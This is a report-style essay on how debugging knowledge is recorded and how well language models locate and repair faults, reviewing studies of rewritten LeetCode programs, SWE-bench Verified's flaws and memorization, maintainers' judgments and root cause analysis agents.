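Recordings, such as the streamed sessions that Li and Coblenz studied, best preserve the order in which programmers search for a bug, although they contain only what people did and said. Agents' sessions are much easier to collect, and Meta's researchers used 3 million of them to train CWM. But the dead ends in those sessions were reached by models, so they are a poor guide to where an experienced programmer would have looked first.

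Prevented faults leave the least evidence. Code review sometimes records them, because one programmer objects to another's change before it becomes part of the project. Of the 49 pull requests that Sun and colleagues analysed, 14 had review comments attached to particular lines. If a colleague objects before anyone writes code, there may be nothing to attach a comment to.

### Guides that companies keep

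Companies write down much more about failures than they publish. Their engineers keep "troubleshooting guides", which give the steps for dealing with a particular kind of incident. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *From General Agents to RCA Experts*, collect figures on these guides from earlier research:

- Shetty and colleagues (2022) counted more than 4,000 guides at Microsoft, linked to thousands of incidents. When engineers had the right guide for an incident of the second-highest severity, they took about 13 hours on average to bring it under control, compared with 18 otherwise.
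- Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2020) found that 36.2% of incidents with a recorded guide happened at least twice.
- Ghosh and colleagues (2022) studied 152 severe incidents, and engineers brought more than 90% of them under control with procedures of this kind.

The guides may not account for all of the five hours saved, because incidents that already have a guide are probably of a familiar kind, and those tend to be easier. The recurrence figure is also limited, because it covers only incidents that somebody thought worth a guide. Still, if more than a third of these incidents recur, a model with access to the guides should have a real advantage over one trained only on public text.

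Guides also usually focus on what to do. Huang and colleagues note that deeper knowledge of causes remains in postmortems, which earlier researchers called "not directly reusable" because they have no fixed structure.

Private notes can record a suspicion that turned out to be wrong. Huang and colleagues describe an engineer at a large cloud company who saw the number of active database sessions drop from 391 to 52 and blamed the database. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that fixing it hadn't helped. The real cause was in another part of the system, where processor use had risen from 1.6% to 98%. The engineer wrote down how the fault had spread, and added that session counts fluctuate under load and are not a reliable sign by themselves. When another alert came in six days later, the engineer went straight to the right measurements. The repair was to restart the overloaded component,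 so a commit would probably not have mentioned the database.

### Fewer questions in public

People have almost stopped adding to the best-known public collection of programming questions. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives these counts from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the highest) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
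| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives somewhat different figures from the same database, including 3,314 for December 2025, but shows the same trend. The counts exclude deleted questions. Questions from older months have had more time to be deleted, so the true fall is probably steeper.

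The decline in questions on Stack Overflow began before ChatGPT. People asked 2.18 million questions in 2016 and 1.34 million in 2022. The site's treatment of newcomers may be one cause. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, got no response or were voted down without explanation. People also have less need to ask new questions when the site already has about 24 million. But neither of these gradual causes explains a fall of 99% in less than four years.

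At first, the questions that disappeared from the site were mostly on topics it already covered. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes an analysis by Sharma and Li of 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023. After ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. If models were answering only routine questions, the public record would lose little besides repetition.

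That can no longer be the whole explanation. If a rise of 1,672 was 3.9%, the site had been receiving roughly 43,000 questions about new combinations each month. In September 2026, it received 969 questions of every kind, so the monthly number about new combinations has also fallen by at least 97%.

Researchers disagree about who has left. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a study by Du and colleagues of seven communities on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. In the communities whose questions AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by nearly half after ChatGPT's release, while the committed regulars mostly stayed. But The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports that Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow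 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing faster and faster. The findings may differ because the studies cover different groups of sites. If both are right about Stack Overflow, it is losing both the people who would answer hard questions and the newcomers who might have learned to answer them.

In Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company's senior vice-president of community argues that critics mistake a change in how people access its knowledge for the loss of that knowledge. That is fair for the archive, since an explanation of connection pools from 2015 may still be correct and useful. But it won't help with a fault in a library that came out this year. For that, a model will depend more on documentation, bug reports and its own experiments.

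### Text written for agents and by them

Programmers have begun to write down some of the knowledge they used to pass on in conversation. Many projects now include a file of instructions that a coding agent reads before it starts work. In *From Correctness to Collaboration*, Dong, Sampath and colleagues (2025) analysed 91 of these files, each from a different project at one global technology company. Together the files contained roughly 1,300 rules.

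Many of the rules concern how a particular project runs its tests, manages its dependencies or names things. One team listed files of existing helper functions that the agent should check before writing its own. Such a list might have prevented some of the failures that Jiang and colleagues blamed on knowledge in developers' minds. Other teams told their agents to record what they learned from mistakes and apply it to later tasks. In Collins's terms this is relational knowledge, and programmers have a new reason to write it down, because an agent can't pick it up from casual conversation with colleagues.

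The examples that Dong and colleagues quote give instructions but rarely describe the failures that led to them. One team told its agent to make sure that a new test builds before going further, presumably because continuing with a broken build had once caused problems. An agent can follow the rule without knowing what happened, but knowing would help it judge when an exception is safe. Naur thought rules could never fully supply that kind of judgement. The files in this study also belonged to a company, but open-source projects publish similar ones, often named AGENTS.md, so this part of the public record is growing.

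Agents are also adding to the public record, and their commit messages look good. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) rates 70.4% of 2,823 commit messages from agents' security work as high quality, based on whether they include both a description and a rationale. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compares 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people. The agents' commit messages matched the code slightly better (average similarity of 0.72, against 0.68 for people), but people summarized whole pull requests slightly better.

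A message that matches the code closely may still add little to it. An agent can work out a plausible reason from the code and its instructions, but it can't mention that the accountants need their figures by three if nobody has told it. A later model trained on such messages would partly be learning from an earlier model's guesses.

### What laboratories buy and collect

Most programmers who have stopped asking questions in public still ask them, but their questions now go to the companies that run AI tools. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of surveyed developers who use these tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025.

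A session with a coding agent can be a better record of debugging than anything described so far. When Böckeler redirected an agent from a build's settings to a folder of libraries, the session would have contained the symptom, the agent's wrong guess and an experienced person's correction, in order. Whether a company may train on such a session depends on the company's terms and what the customer has agreed to. Sessions also usually end before anyone knows whether the fix lasted.

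Laboratories can also pay experienced programmers to solve problems and explain how they did it. They can ask for what commit messages lack, including the suspicions that turned out to be wrong. But these experts will often be working on unfamiliar programs, as Vessey's programmers were, so their demonstrations can teach general debugging methods and knowledge of technologies but little about specific systems. The demonstrations also leave out whatever the experts can't explain.

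The clearest published figures are for licensed text. According to PPC Land, the discussion site Reddit earned $36 million from data licensing in one quarter. Stack Overflow also licenses its archive, but its users' posts are available under Creative Commons licences, which PPC Land thinks leaves the company with much less bargaining power. AI laboratories publish far less about how many debugging demonstrations they buy or how many customer sessions they train on. This makes it hard to tell how much of a commercial model's debugging skill comes from public code and how much comes from experts who were paid by its maker or were its customers.

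## How well models find and repair faults in unfamiliar code

When researchers build a test from public code, the model may already have been trained on the answers. It may then find a fault either by analyzing what the code does or by recalling the correct version. The online shop's code has never been public, so a model that analyzes code should do nearly as well there as on a famous open-source project, while one that relies mostly on recall would do much worse.

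Researchers can test for this by changing how a program looks without changing what it does. The changed code no longer matches the text a model was trained on, but a reader who understands the program can still find the fault.

### Planted faults in rewritten programs

In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) ran this test on current models in October 2026. They started with 150 problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. Each problem had a description, a correct solution in Python and a set of tests.

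The researchers planted faults by changing one expression on one line. The change could be a number off by one, a wrong arithmetic operator, a wrong logical condition, a wrong variable, or a fixed value such as 0 in place of the computed result. They kept only faults that made at least one test fail, which left 610 faults in 144 short programs. The typical easy solution had 8 lines and the typical hard one had 19.

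They then rewrote each faulty program in five ways.

| Rewriting | What it does | Typical growth in length | Effect on accuracy without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | Replaces variable names with single letters | None | −1.0 to +0.1 points |
| State and literals | Disguises numbers and splits expressions into steps | 71% | −1.0 to +0.1 points |
| Distractors | Adds code that never runs, conditions that are always true and irrelevant warnings | 400% | −1.0 to +0.1 points |
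| Control flow | Restructures loops and adds double negations | 169% | −2.1 points (Luna 6), −2.4 (Qwen 3.8) |
| Maximal mix | Combines these and moves code into new functions | 450% | −3.8 points (Luna 6), −2.1 (Qwen 3.8) |

One of the programs calculates the largest profit from buying a share on one day and selling it later. It tracks the lowest price so far and subtracts it from each new price. Daxerer and colleagues changed the minus sign to a plus. Because the lowest price starts at infinity, the faulty program returns an infinite profit. The "state and literals" version gives the same wrong answer but looks quite different. The profit starts at 7 − 7 instead of 0, and three lines replace the faulty one. The first adds the two prices and stores the sum under a meaningless name, the second compares that sum with the best profit so far, and the third saves the larger of the two.

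To make sure of that, Daxerer and colleagues applied each rewriting to the correct program as well. They kept a rewritten pair only if the correct version still passed every test, the faulty version failed at exactly the same point as before, and undoing the planted change repaired it. This left 3,022 rewritten programs.

The three models were Sol 6.1 and Luna 6 from OpenAI, and Qwen 3.8, a 27-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that anyone may download. Each model received the problem description and the numbered lines of code, but not the tests. It was told that the code contained one bug and asked which line was most likely to contain it. Each model tried every program twice in each of three settings, which makes 65,376 runs. In the first setting it had no tools, in the second it could choose to run the program or step through it in a debugger, and in the third it was told to do so.

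| Model | Original programs, no tools | Rewritten programs, no tools | Rewritten programs, told to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sol 6.1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 99.2% |
| Luna 6 | 98.2% | 96.7% | 98.8% |

Renaming made almost no difference to the models' performance, and neither did adding four lines of clutter for every original line. Renaming preserved only 40% of the original four-token sequences, so it should have lowered performance sharply if the models had been matching familiar text.

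The rewritings that did cause errors contained double negations, such as "if it is not the case that the price is not lower". On the two rewritings that used them, Luna 6 gave 116 wrong answers without tools, 91 of them for faults it had located both times in the original program. In about 71% of those 91 new errors, the model chose a correct condition with a double negation as the fault, although such conditions made up less than 8% of the lines. Choosing the strangest line may be reasonable when the program is known to contain a planted bug, and some of the real faults did consist of an added or missing "not".

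A model could name the right line by luck, so Daxerer and colleagues also checked a sample of the models' explanations. A language model judged the explanations, and one of the researchers verified its verdicts. The explanation identified the planted fault in 192 of 195 cases. In 135 of those, the model had named a neighbouring line of a statement that the rewriting had split up, which the main results count as correct. If only the exact line counts, Luna 6's accuracy on rewritten programs falls from 96.7% to 89.4%, but the explanations suggest that it correctly identified nearly all of the faults for which it named a neighbouring line.

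### What a debugger adds

Telling the models to use the tools removed 63% of Luna 6's remaining errors on rewritten programs and 61% of Qwen 3.8's. A model that runs the program can see that a double negation is harmless. But the models processed 15 to 27 times as many tokens and took five to eight times as long.

The starting cost was tiny, so these multiples amount to small increases in dollars. Luna 6's bill for 1,000 rewritten programs rose from $0.32 to $1.60, and the model located about 21 more faults, at roughly six cents each. Each additional fault Qwen 3.8 located cost about $1.40. Sol 6.1's bill rose by more than $10 with no improvement, because the model already made almost no errors.

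When the tools were optional, the models used the debugger in at most 6.2% of runs on rewritten programs. Sol 6.1 and Qwen 3.8 usually wrote a short script that ran the program on a few inputs, while Luna 6 called no tool in 88% of runs. Qwen 3.8 still gained as much as when it was told to use the tools, but Luna 6 gained 1.5 points instead of 2.1. Almost half of Luna 6's gain came from runs in which it used no tool, so running the program can't explain all of that gain.

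Earlier agents often did worse with a debugger than without one. In one experiment that Daxerer and colleagues cite, an agent's repair rate was 67.9% when it used Python's debugger through a program that kept track of the debugger's state, but 25.7% when it used the debugger directly. Current models can operate a debugger, but they don't need one to follow twenty lines of code, just as a programmer doesn't need one for a program they can hold entirely in mind.

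### What rewriting cannot hide

Rewriting the code reduced earlier models' performance much more. In *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability*, Haroon, Khan and colleagues (2025) planted faults in different parts of programs and gave ten models the code and a description of what it should do. After the researchers changed the code without changing its behaviour, the models missed 78% of the faults they had previously located. Some of the changes only added code that never ran.

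Better models probably explain much of the improvement since then. Daxerer and colleagues note that earlier models predicted the output of 46% to 81% of very short Python functions in a standard test, while recent ones predict 93% to 98%. But the two experiments differ in ways that favour the newer result. Haroon and colleagues used programs averaging 250 lines, more than ten times as long as a typical hard solution in the October study. They also counted only faults that a model had located in the original program. A model that finds a fault by a lucky guess will often miss it in the rewritten program, even if the rewriting does no harm, so this makes the loss look larger.

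The October results rule out the simplest kind of recall, in which a model finds the line that differs from a memorized text, but another kind is still possible. All the problems appeared before July 2024 and came from a collection meant for training models. The rewriting also left their descriptions unchanged, so a model could recognize the share-price problem, recall the usual solution, and look for the step that doesn't fit. Daxerer and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe their results only as a measure of sensitivity to rewriting.

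A model that does this still has to work out what disguised code does before it can compare the code with a remembered method. Experienced programmers do much the same when they recognize an algorithm in someone else's program. But the shop's accounts report is not a standard problem with a known solution, and nobody has written down precisely everything it should do.

The faults were also simple. Four of the five kinds correspond to patterns that cover about a quarter of the bugs in one collection of 73,013 from Python projects. The remaining bugs in that collection may involve several lines or files. *RepoDebug* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on faults planted in code files from 63 GitHub projects. The models did poorly, especially with longer code or several faults. The strongest was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old, so the result is better evidence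 of which bugs are hard than of how current models would do.

### Repairs that change too much

A model that has located a fault must still repair it without damaging the rest of the program. Training on tests alone doesn't teach this, as Zhan and colleagues found with their small model, because a one-line repair and a twenty-line rewrite receive the same reward if both pass.

Researchers measured the precision of an edit, which is roughly the share of changed lines that the repair needed. If a model changes ten lines to correct a one-line fault, its precision is about 10%. Lines in a failed repair count as unnecessary. The researchers also asked the models to fix 1,512 programs that were already correct.

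| Model | Bugs repaired | Precision of edits | Correct programs left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 (27 billion parameters), before this training | 72.9% | 49.8% | 31.1% |
| The same model, rewarded for passing tests | 76.3% | 43.2% | 26.9% |
| The same model, rewarded for tests and precise edits | 79.3% | 79.2% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 82.0% | 53.5% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.1% | 61.5% | 48.0% |

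The second reward therefore helps both the 4-billion-parameter model and larger ones. The 27-billion-parameter model made more precise edits than GPT-5.6 Sol but repaired fewer bugs.

The 27-billion-parameter model already changed more than two thirds of the correct programs before Zhan and colleagues trained it, and rewarding it only for passing tests made this tendency somewhat worse. That supports a weaker claim than theirs, which is that test-only rewards are the root cause of both unnecessary edits and imaginary bugs. Earlier training of the same kind by Qwen's makers may have caused the tendency, but this experiment can't show that.

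Large edits take longer to review, even when they work, because someone has to read every changed line. They can also break something the tests don't cover. If an agent at the shop corrected the connection settings but also rewrote the surrounding code, an engineer would have to check all of it before the next night's report.

### Asking for a fix when nothing is wrong

GPT-5.6 Sol unnecessarily changed just over half of the correct programs. Most of those it changed still passed their tests, but 9.3% of all the correct programs failed afterwards. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a cheaper model, the figure was 21.5%.

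The request may have misled the models, since people who ask for a fix usually have a bug. Luna 6 seems to have made a similar mistake when it identified a double negation as the fault because there had to be one somewhere in the code. Zhan and colleagues found some direct evidence of this effect in the models' written reasoning. A 9-billion-parameter model they had trained on tests alone sometimes inferred that there must be a bug because the prompt implied one, while the version trained with both rewards almost never did.

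That version also considered many more possible faults. On correct programs, it suggested 27.6 per thousand words of reasoning, compared with 10.8 for the version trained on tests alone and 4.7 for the model before either kind of training. It left the code unchanged in 68% of the cases where it suggested the most faults and 21% of those where it suggested the fewest. This resembles how Vessey's experts kept several possible causes in mind while they read. Nobody had trained the model on correct programs or told it to consider more possibilities.

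When any of the trained models confidently finished reasoning before its length limit, it still edited the correct program 85% to 99% of the time. Much of the restraint must therefore have come from runs that used up the limit without settling on a fault, rather than from the model concluding that the code was fine. An experienced programmer who has checked the likely causes can say that the code is correct and that the complaint must have another explanation, such as a configuration file, but these models were still poor at that.

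Larger models seem to make some unnecessary edits more out of habit than from a lack of ability. When Zhan and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the smaller model's reasoning about a bug, the precision of its edits rose by 4.6 points and its repair rate by 1.2. Qwen3.8-Max's precision rose by 12.4 points, but its repair rate fell slightly.

In one test of models as agents in real projects, the researchers applied the correct repair before the agent started work and then gave it the original complaint. The 27-billion-parameter model broke 11.0% of these projects before the researchers trained it, 13.1% after training on tests alone, and 8.9% after training with both rewards.

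### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its value

When a test uses real projects, models may again recall repairs rather than work them out, because the repairs are public. The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 well-known Python projects, and models have trained on the code, the release notes and sometimes the repairs themselves. By February 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%. OpenAI, which had helped create the benchmark, then stopped reporting scores on it.

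OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that some of the benchmark's tests are unfair. At least six software engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had often failed, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. About 36% of the 138 had tests that accepted only one way of writing the repair. In one case, the tests required a new function called get_annotation, which the bug report didn't mention. Another 19% tested for things that the problem description left out. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked repairs to two other faults.

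About 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, are flawed. A model that relied only on what it was given would struggle to score much above 84%, however good it was at debugging. As models approached that level, further gains increasingly depended on luck or memorization.

OpenAI also found direct evidence of memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had considered almost impossible. One required a setting called edit_only, which the problem description didn't mention, but the model's reasoning included the detail that this setting appeared in about version 4.1 of the project. OpenAI then used another model to prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. Each reproduced the human repair, or details of it, for at least one problem. Gemini did so when given only the problem's identification number. A model that remembers some repairs may still work out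 others, but its score doesn't show how many it remembered.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, the harder set that Wei and colleagues had used to test self-play. The best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of these tasks are broken too, and withdraws the recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete repair passes. OpenAI's reviewers named this as the main problem in 4% to 9% of all tasks, depending on whether agents or engineers reviewed them, so weak tests probably explain only some of those passes.

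Most of the training experiments described earlier used SWE-bench Verified. These problems affect their results less when they compare two versions of one model, because both versions are scored on the same flawed tests and usually started with the same memorized material. The flaws matter more when somebody reads a score of 80% as the share of real bugs that a model can repair.

### What maintainers would accept

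A project's maintainers, the people responsible for its code, may refuse a repair even if it passes fair tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 repairs by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. All but 31 of the repairs had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers worked on GitHub, much as they normally would, and did not know whether a person or a model had written each repair.

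Reviewers disagree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human repairs that the projects had accepted. The reviewers approved 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, which turns 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the models' repairs that passed the tests.

They gave three main reasons. The mildest was poor quality, such as wordy code or a style that did not fit the project. Other repairs solved the reported problem but broke something else. The most serious reason was that a repair did not fix the fault properly, even though it had passed the tests. Repairs by Claude 4 Opus were approved about as often as those by its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its rejected repairs passed the tests and failed only on quality. The next model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, improved mostly on quality.

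The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, whereas the human repairs had already been through review, and their authors could respond to comments. METR thinks better instructions might remove many of the quality problems, and does not claim that the models lacked the ability. But the review was lenient in one way, since METR asked the maintainers not to reject repairs for lacking new tests. The models are also at least a year old, and the typical human repair changed only about 17 lines, so the results are weak evidence about current models or larger bugs.

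METR had the maintainers review repairs that had failed the tests on 27 problems, and they would have accepted a repair for only one of those problems. This appears to conflict with OpenAI's audit, in which OpenAI found unfair tests in more than half of the problems it examined. The results probably differ because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, often because of bad tests, while many of the failed repairs in METR's sample may have been wrong.

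### Grading by a maintainer's standards

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark to test whether a maintainer would merge a model's change. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing FrontierCode* that writing correct code is no longer enough. For the version described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers created tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each, and wrote a list of criteria for every task. A change that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero. Otherwise, the score is a weighted total of all the criteria.

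The tasks are deliberately vague, like ordinary requests at work, so an agent has to work out which existing functions to reuse, which conventions the project follows and what to test. Some criteria check for thoroughness. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was not thorough enough in the Jenkins trial, where it guarded only one way of deleting a running job.

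When Cognition published the new version of FrontierCode in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version, FrontierCode 1.1. Other models' scores fell much more. Kimi K3's fell from 44.2% to 17.7%, and the gap between the best and worst of the eight models grew from 11 points to 28. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published two weeks later, reports a best score of 49.1%, by Claude Fable 5.2.

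A change can earn partial credit, so Fable's 49.1% is not the share of its changes that a maintainer would merge. The tasks include performance improvements and other work besides bug repairs, and they are larger than most repairs. It would help to know how well an experienced programmer new to each project would do. METR's reviewers rejected almost a third of the human repairs that their own projects had accepted, so people may not be able to get a perfect score either.

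Memorized solutions help models less on FrontierCode 2.0 than they did on SWE-bench Verified. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally accepted, partly because reviewers found cases the original had handled badly. A model that had memorized the original would sometimes reproduce its mistakes. The projects are still public, however, so a model may be more familiar with them than with the shop's code.

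The low scores fit the view that models are better at finding a fault than at knowing a project's other requirements. Much of what Cognition tests is recorded in the repository, where an agent can find it if it searches. In Collins's terms, it is mostly relational knowledge. The remaining gap between models and maintainers is therefore not evidence that maintainers know something nobody can put into words.

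### Faults that nobody had reported

Models have also found faults that were in no public record, so they can't have been remembering a repair. On October 21, 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers had found them through audits with models from OpenAI and Google. The flaws were real, since attackers had used them to break into a researcher's decoy servers within five days, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

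PHP has been public for about three decades, and it is so widely used on the web that both attackers and defenders have a strong reason to read its code. They had still missed two critical flaws. In a smaller case at Cognition, an agent checking the benchmark's tasks found a security flaw in code that a project had already accepted. Staff confirmed the flaw and told the project's maintainers.

A model may well have recognized a familiar type of flaw in these cases, as an experienced auditor would. This use of the public record carries over to new code, including private code like the shop's.

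The PHP case doesn't show how often such audits succeed. The researchers chose what to examine and which of the models' suspicions to report, and a count of successes leaves out the false alarms they had to reject. There could be many false alarms if the models behaved like those that changed half or more of the correct programs they were given. An audit also differs from most debugging because an auditor can report any serious flaw, while an engineer usually has to find the cause of a failure that somebody has noticed, such as the shop's timeouts at two in the morning.

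## How well models diagnose running systems, and what past incidents add

When a running service fails, engineers usually start from a symptom, and the fault behind it may be several programs away. A large web service consists of many small programs, or "microservices", that call one another over a network. If the program that tracks stock stops responding, the shopping cart that depends on it returns errors. The web page that depends on the cart then returns errors too, which sets off an alarm for the page rather than for the stock program.

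Engineers look for the cause in the system's telemetry, which consists mainly of metrics, logs and traces. Metrics are measurements over time, such as processor use or requests per minute. Logs are lines of text that programs write as they run, including error messages. Traces follow individual requests between programs and show where each slowed down or failed. During the online shop's timeouts, the metrics would show every database connection in use from two o'clock, the traces would show requests waiting for a connection, and a log might record the start of the accounts report.

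In most tests of this kind of diagnosis, an agent only has to name the faulty component. That isn't enough for the shop, which still has to decide what to do about the accounts report after identifying it.

### Letting the model choose what to read

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares many ways of diagnosing the same 90 failures. The collection, RCAtlas, draws on eight public datasets, whose makers caused most of the faults on purpose. For each failure, the agent gets a list of components and the telemetry from before and during the incident. It succeeds if the first component it names is the faulty one. A random guess succeeds 5.5% of the time.

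Three of the harnesses were simple. One puts a prepared selection of the telemetry into a single request to the model. Another lets the model search the raw data with SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The third is Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, which writes and runs its own analysis programs. Bi and colleagues compared these with five agents that other researchers designed for root cause analysis. Each agent prescribes part of the investigation, for instance by making the model follow a written procedure or report at set stages.

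| Method | Model calls fixed in advance | Named the cause first |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | None | 77.2% |
| SQL agent | None | 72.8% |
| Single request | None | 65.3% |
| FoA | 51% | 53.3% |
| RCAgent | 35% | 49.3% |
| RCA-Agent | 29% | 43.3% |
| DecompRCA | 100% | 28.5% |
| mABC | At least 10% | 15.6% |
| Best statistical method (no language model) | – | 38.9% |

The agents' percentages are averages over two or three inexpensive models: Luna 6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. The worst simple harness beat the best published agent by 12 points. However, the published agents that fix fewer calls were not always more accurate. RCA-Agent fixes a smaller share than FoA but was less accurate.

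### A program that stopped receiving requests

One of the 90 failures shows how a fixed procedure can miss the evidence that matters. In a demonstration shop, a program called cart requests stock information from another called inventory. A faulty setting stopped requests from reaching any running copy of inventory, so cart's connections failed. Inventory reported no errors because its incoming requests had fallen from about 1,450 a minute to none. Cart logged "Connection refused" next to inventory's name 609 times, compared with 43 times before the failure.

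Using Luna 6, the SQL agent counted failing calls and found that cart had a problem. It searched the logs for errors, found the refused connections, checked inventory's traffic and identified inventory as the cause. Codex reached the same answer in seven commands. The single-request harness also identified inventory in all three attempts, because its prepared selection happened to include the line from cart's log.

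Flow-of-Action (FoA) chooses a written procedure based on the type of incident. Here it chose a general one with no step for reading logs, and it identified cart as the cause after the first round. The agent mABC starts from the alarm and follows the chain of calls, checking the calls each program receives. It never examined inventory, which was receiving no calls, and it also identified cart as the cause. The best statistical method looks for metrics that rise, so it ranked inventory's collapsing request count 372nd out of 373.

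The comparison is a little unfair to FoA. Its designers expected the alarm to include the type of fault, which would determine the procedure. Bi and colleagues withheld the fault type because it would have given away the answer, and FoA running on Luna 6 fell back on a general procedure in 69 of the 90 cases. FoA did better than Codex, 72% to 67%, on the dataset that the inventory case comes from. The experiment doesn't prove that the fixed steps caused the low scores, because nobody has yet removed them from one of the published agents to see whether its accuracy rises.

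With Codex, Luna 6 named the cause first in 68.9% of cases, and the stronger Sol 6.1 did so in 87.0%. Sol 6.1 was also far more consistent. Over three attempts at every case, Luna 6 solved about a third of the cases in some attempts but not in others, compared with 7% or 8% for Sol 6.1, depending on the harness. Letting a model reason for longer improved results by a few points at most and took up to seven times as long.

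The 87% is hard to compare with an experienced engineer's performance, because no engineers worked on the same cases. Bi and colleagues also excluded failures that left no visible evidence in the telemetry, but engineers have to deal with those too.

### Right answers with gaps in the explanation

*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar ranking on a different system, a demonstration ticket-booking service. It tested nine agents on 500 failures. With the same Qwen model, three general-purpose agents named a faulty program in 78% to 80% of cases, while the five agents built for root cause analysis did so in 43% to 53%. Replacing Qwen with Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised one general-purpose agent's rate from 79.2% to 90.0%.

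Lu and colleagues also traced how each fault had spread and compared this with the agents' accounts. Even when an agent named the right program, it often got the links between programs wrong. No agent averaged more than 0.67 for its account of these links on the cases it had answered correctly, where 1 is a perfect score. An engineer who has to approve a repair needs the agent's account of how the fault spread, because it is the main way to tell whether the diagnosis is sound or a lucky guess.

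The researchers then classified the mistakes in 154 failed investigations by one of the agents. In 54% of the failures with Sonnet and 68% of those with Qwen, the agent never tested whether a problem in one program had spread to the next. It treated silence or missing data as a sign that a program was healthy in 30% and 44% of failures, respectively, and blamed the program with the most dramatic change in 42% and 33%.

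Most of these mistakes break debugging rules that apply to any system, so Lu and colleagues turned them into advice. Before investigating, the agent gets an overview of the available data and a checklist of evidence that agents often skip or misread. Before answering, it must reconcile its conclusion with what it has found. The advice raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 points across all 14 combinations of agent, model and dataset that they tried. The agent that gained the most had been right only 3.5% of the time, while a good general-purpose agent gained 3.5 to 9 points. The advice came from failures in one system and worked on two others, so it is a general method that the agents could already have used but often didn't.

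### What OpsHarness learns from one system's incidents

An agent can't learn from general advice which of a particular system's alarming numbers are harmless. Huang and colleagues give an example from a telecom system in which requests slowed down at about 02:15. The agent blamed a server whose network error count had jumped the most, but that count is always erratic under load. The real cause was an overloaded processor in one container (an isolated package in which a program runs). The container's processor use had risen by much less, but it was normally close to zero.

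The cloud engineer who blamed a database when its number of active sessions fell had made the same kind of mistake. The trouble had started in an overloaded container. Other programs' calls to it slowed down, and the delay spread to the pages that customers saw. The evidence against the database had looked good because the system was also rejecting database connections within about 40 milliseconds, as it might if the database were closing them.

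Huang and colleagues built OpsHarness to collect lessons like these for an ordinary agent such as Codex or Claude Code. It can store the engineer's two notes as rules. One is a hint that a surge in a container's processor use slows remote calls, which then slows pages. The other is a warning not to rely on session counts alone.

After each diagnosis, an engineer marks it right or wrong and states the actual cause. A model then compares successful investigations with failed ones, looks for the step where each failed one went wrong, and proposes small changes to the stored rules. Each proposal must improve either accuracy or cost on the incidents it came from without making the other noticeably worse, and it must do no harm on a separate, varied set of past incidents. About 37% of proposals fail these tests. In later investigations, the agent first reads short summaries of the approaches that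 have worked and opens the detailed rules only as they become relevant.

The main test covered six systems from two public collections. OpsHarness learned from the first 80% of each system's incidents, and the researchers tested it on the rest, about 120 cases in all. These are averages over four models:

| Setup | Correct first answers |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 36.1% |
| Agent shown three similar past investigations | 38.4% |
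| OpsHarness before it has learned anything | 41.4% |
| OpsHarness after learning | 59.0% |

The rise from 36.1% to 59.0% is 22.9 points, or 63.4% of the starting figure. The agents' own scores are lower than in the study by Bi and colleagues, partly because the scoring was stricter. Answers also had to include the type of fault and the time it began if the case specified them. The models were also older, and the strongest was GPT-5.5.

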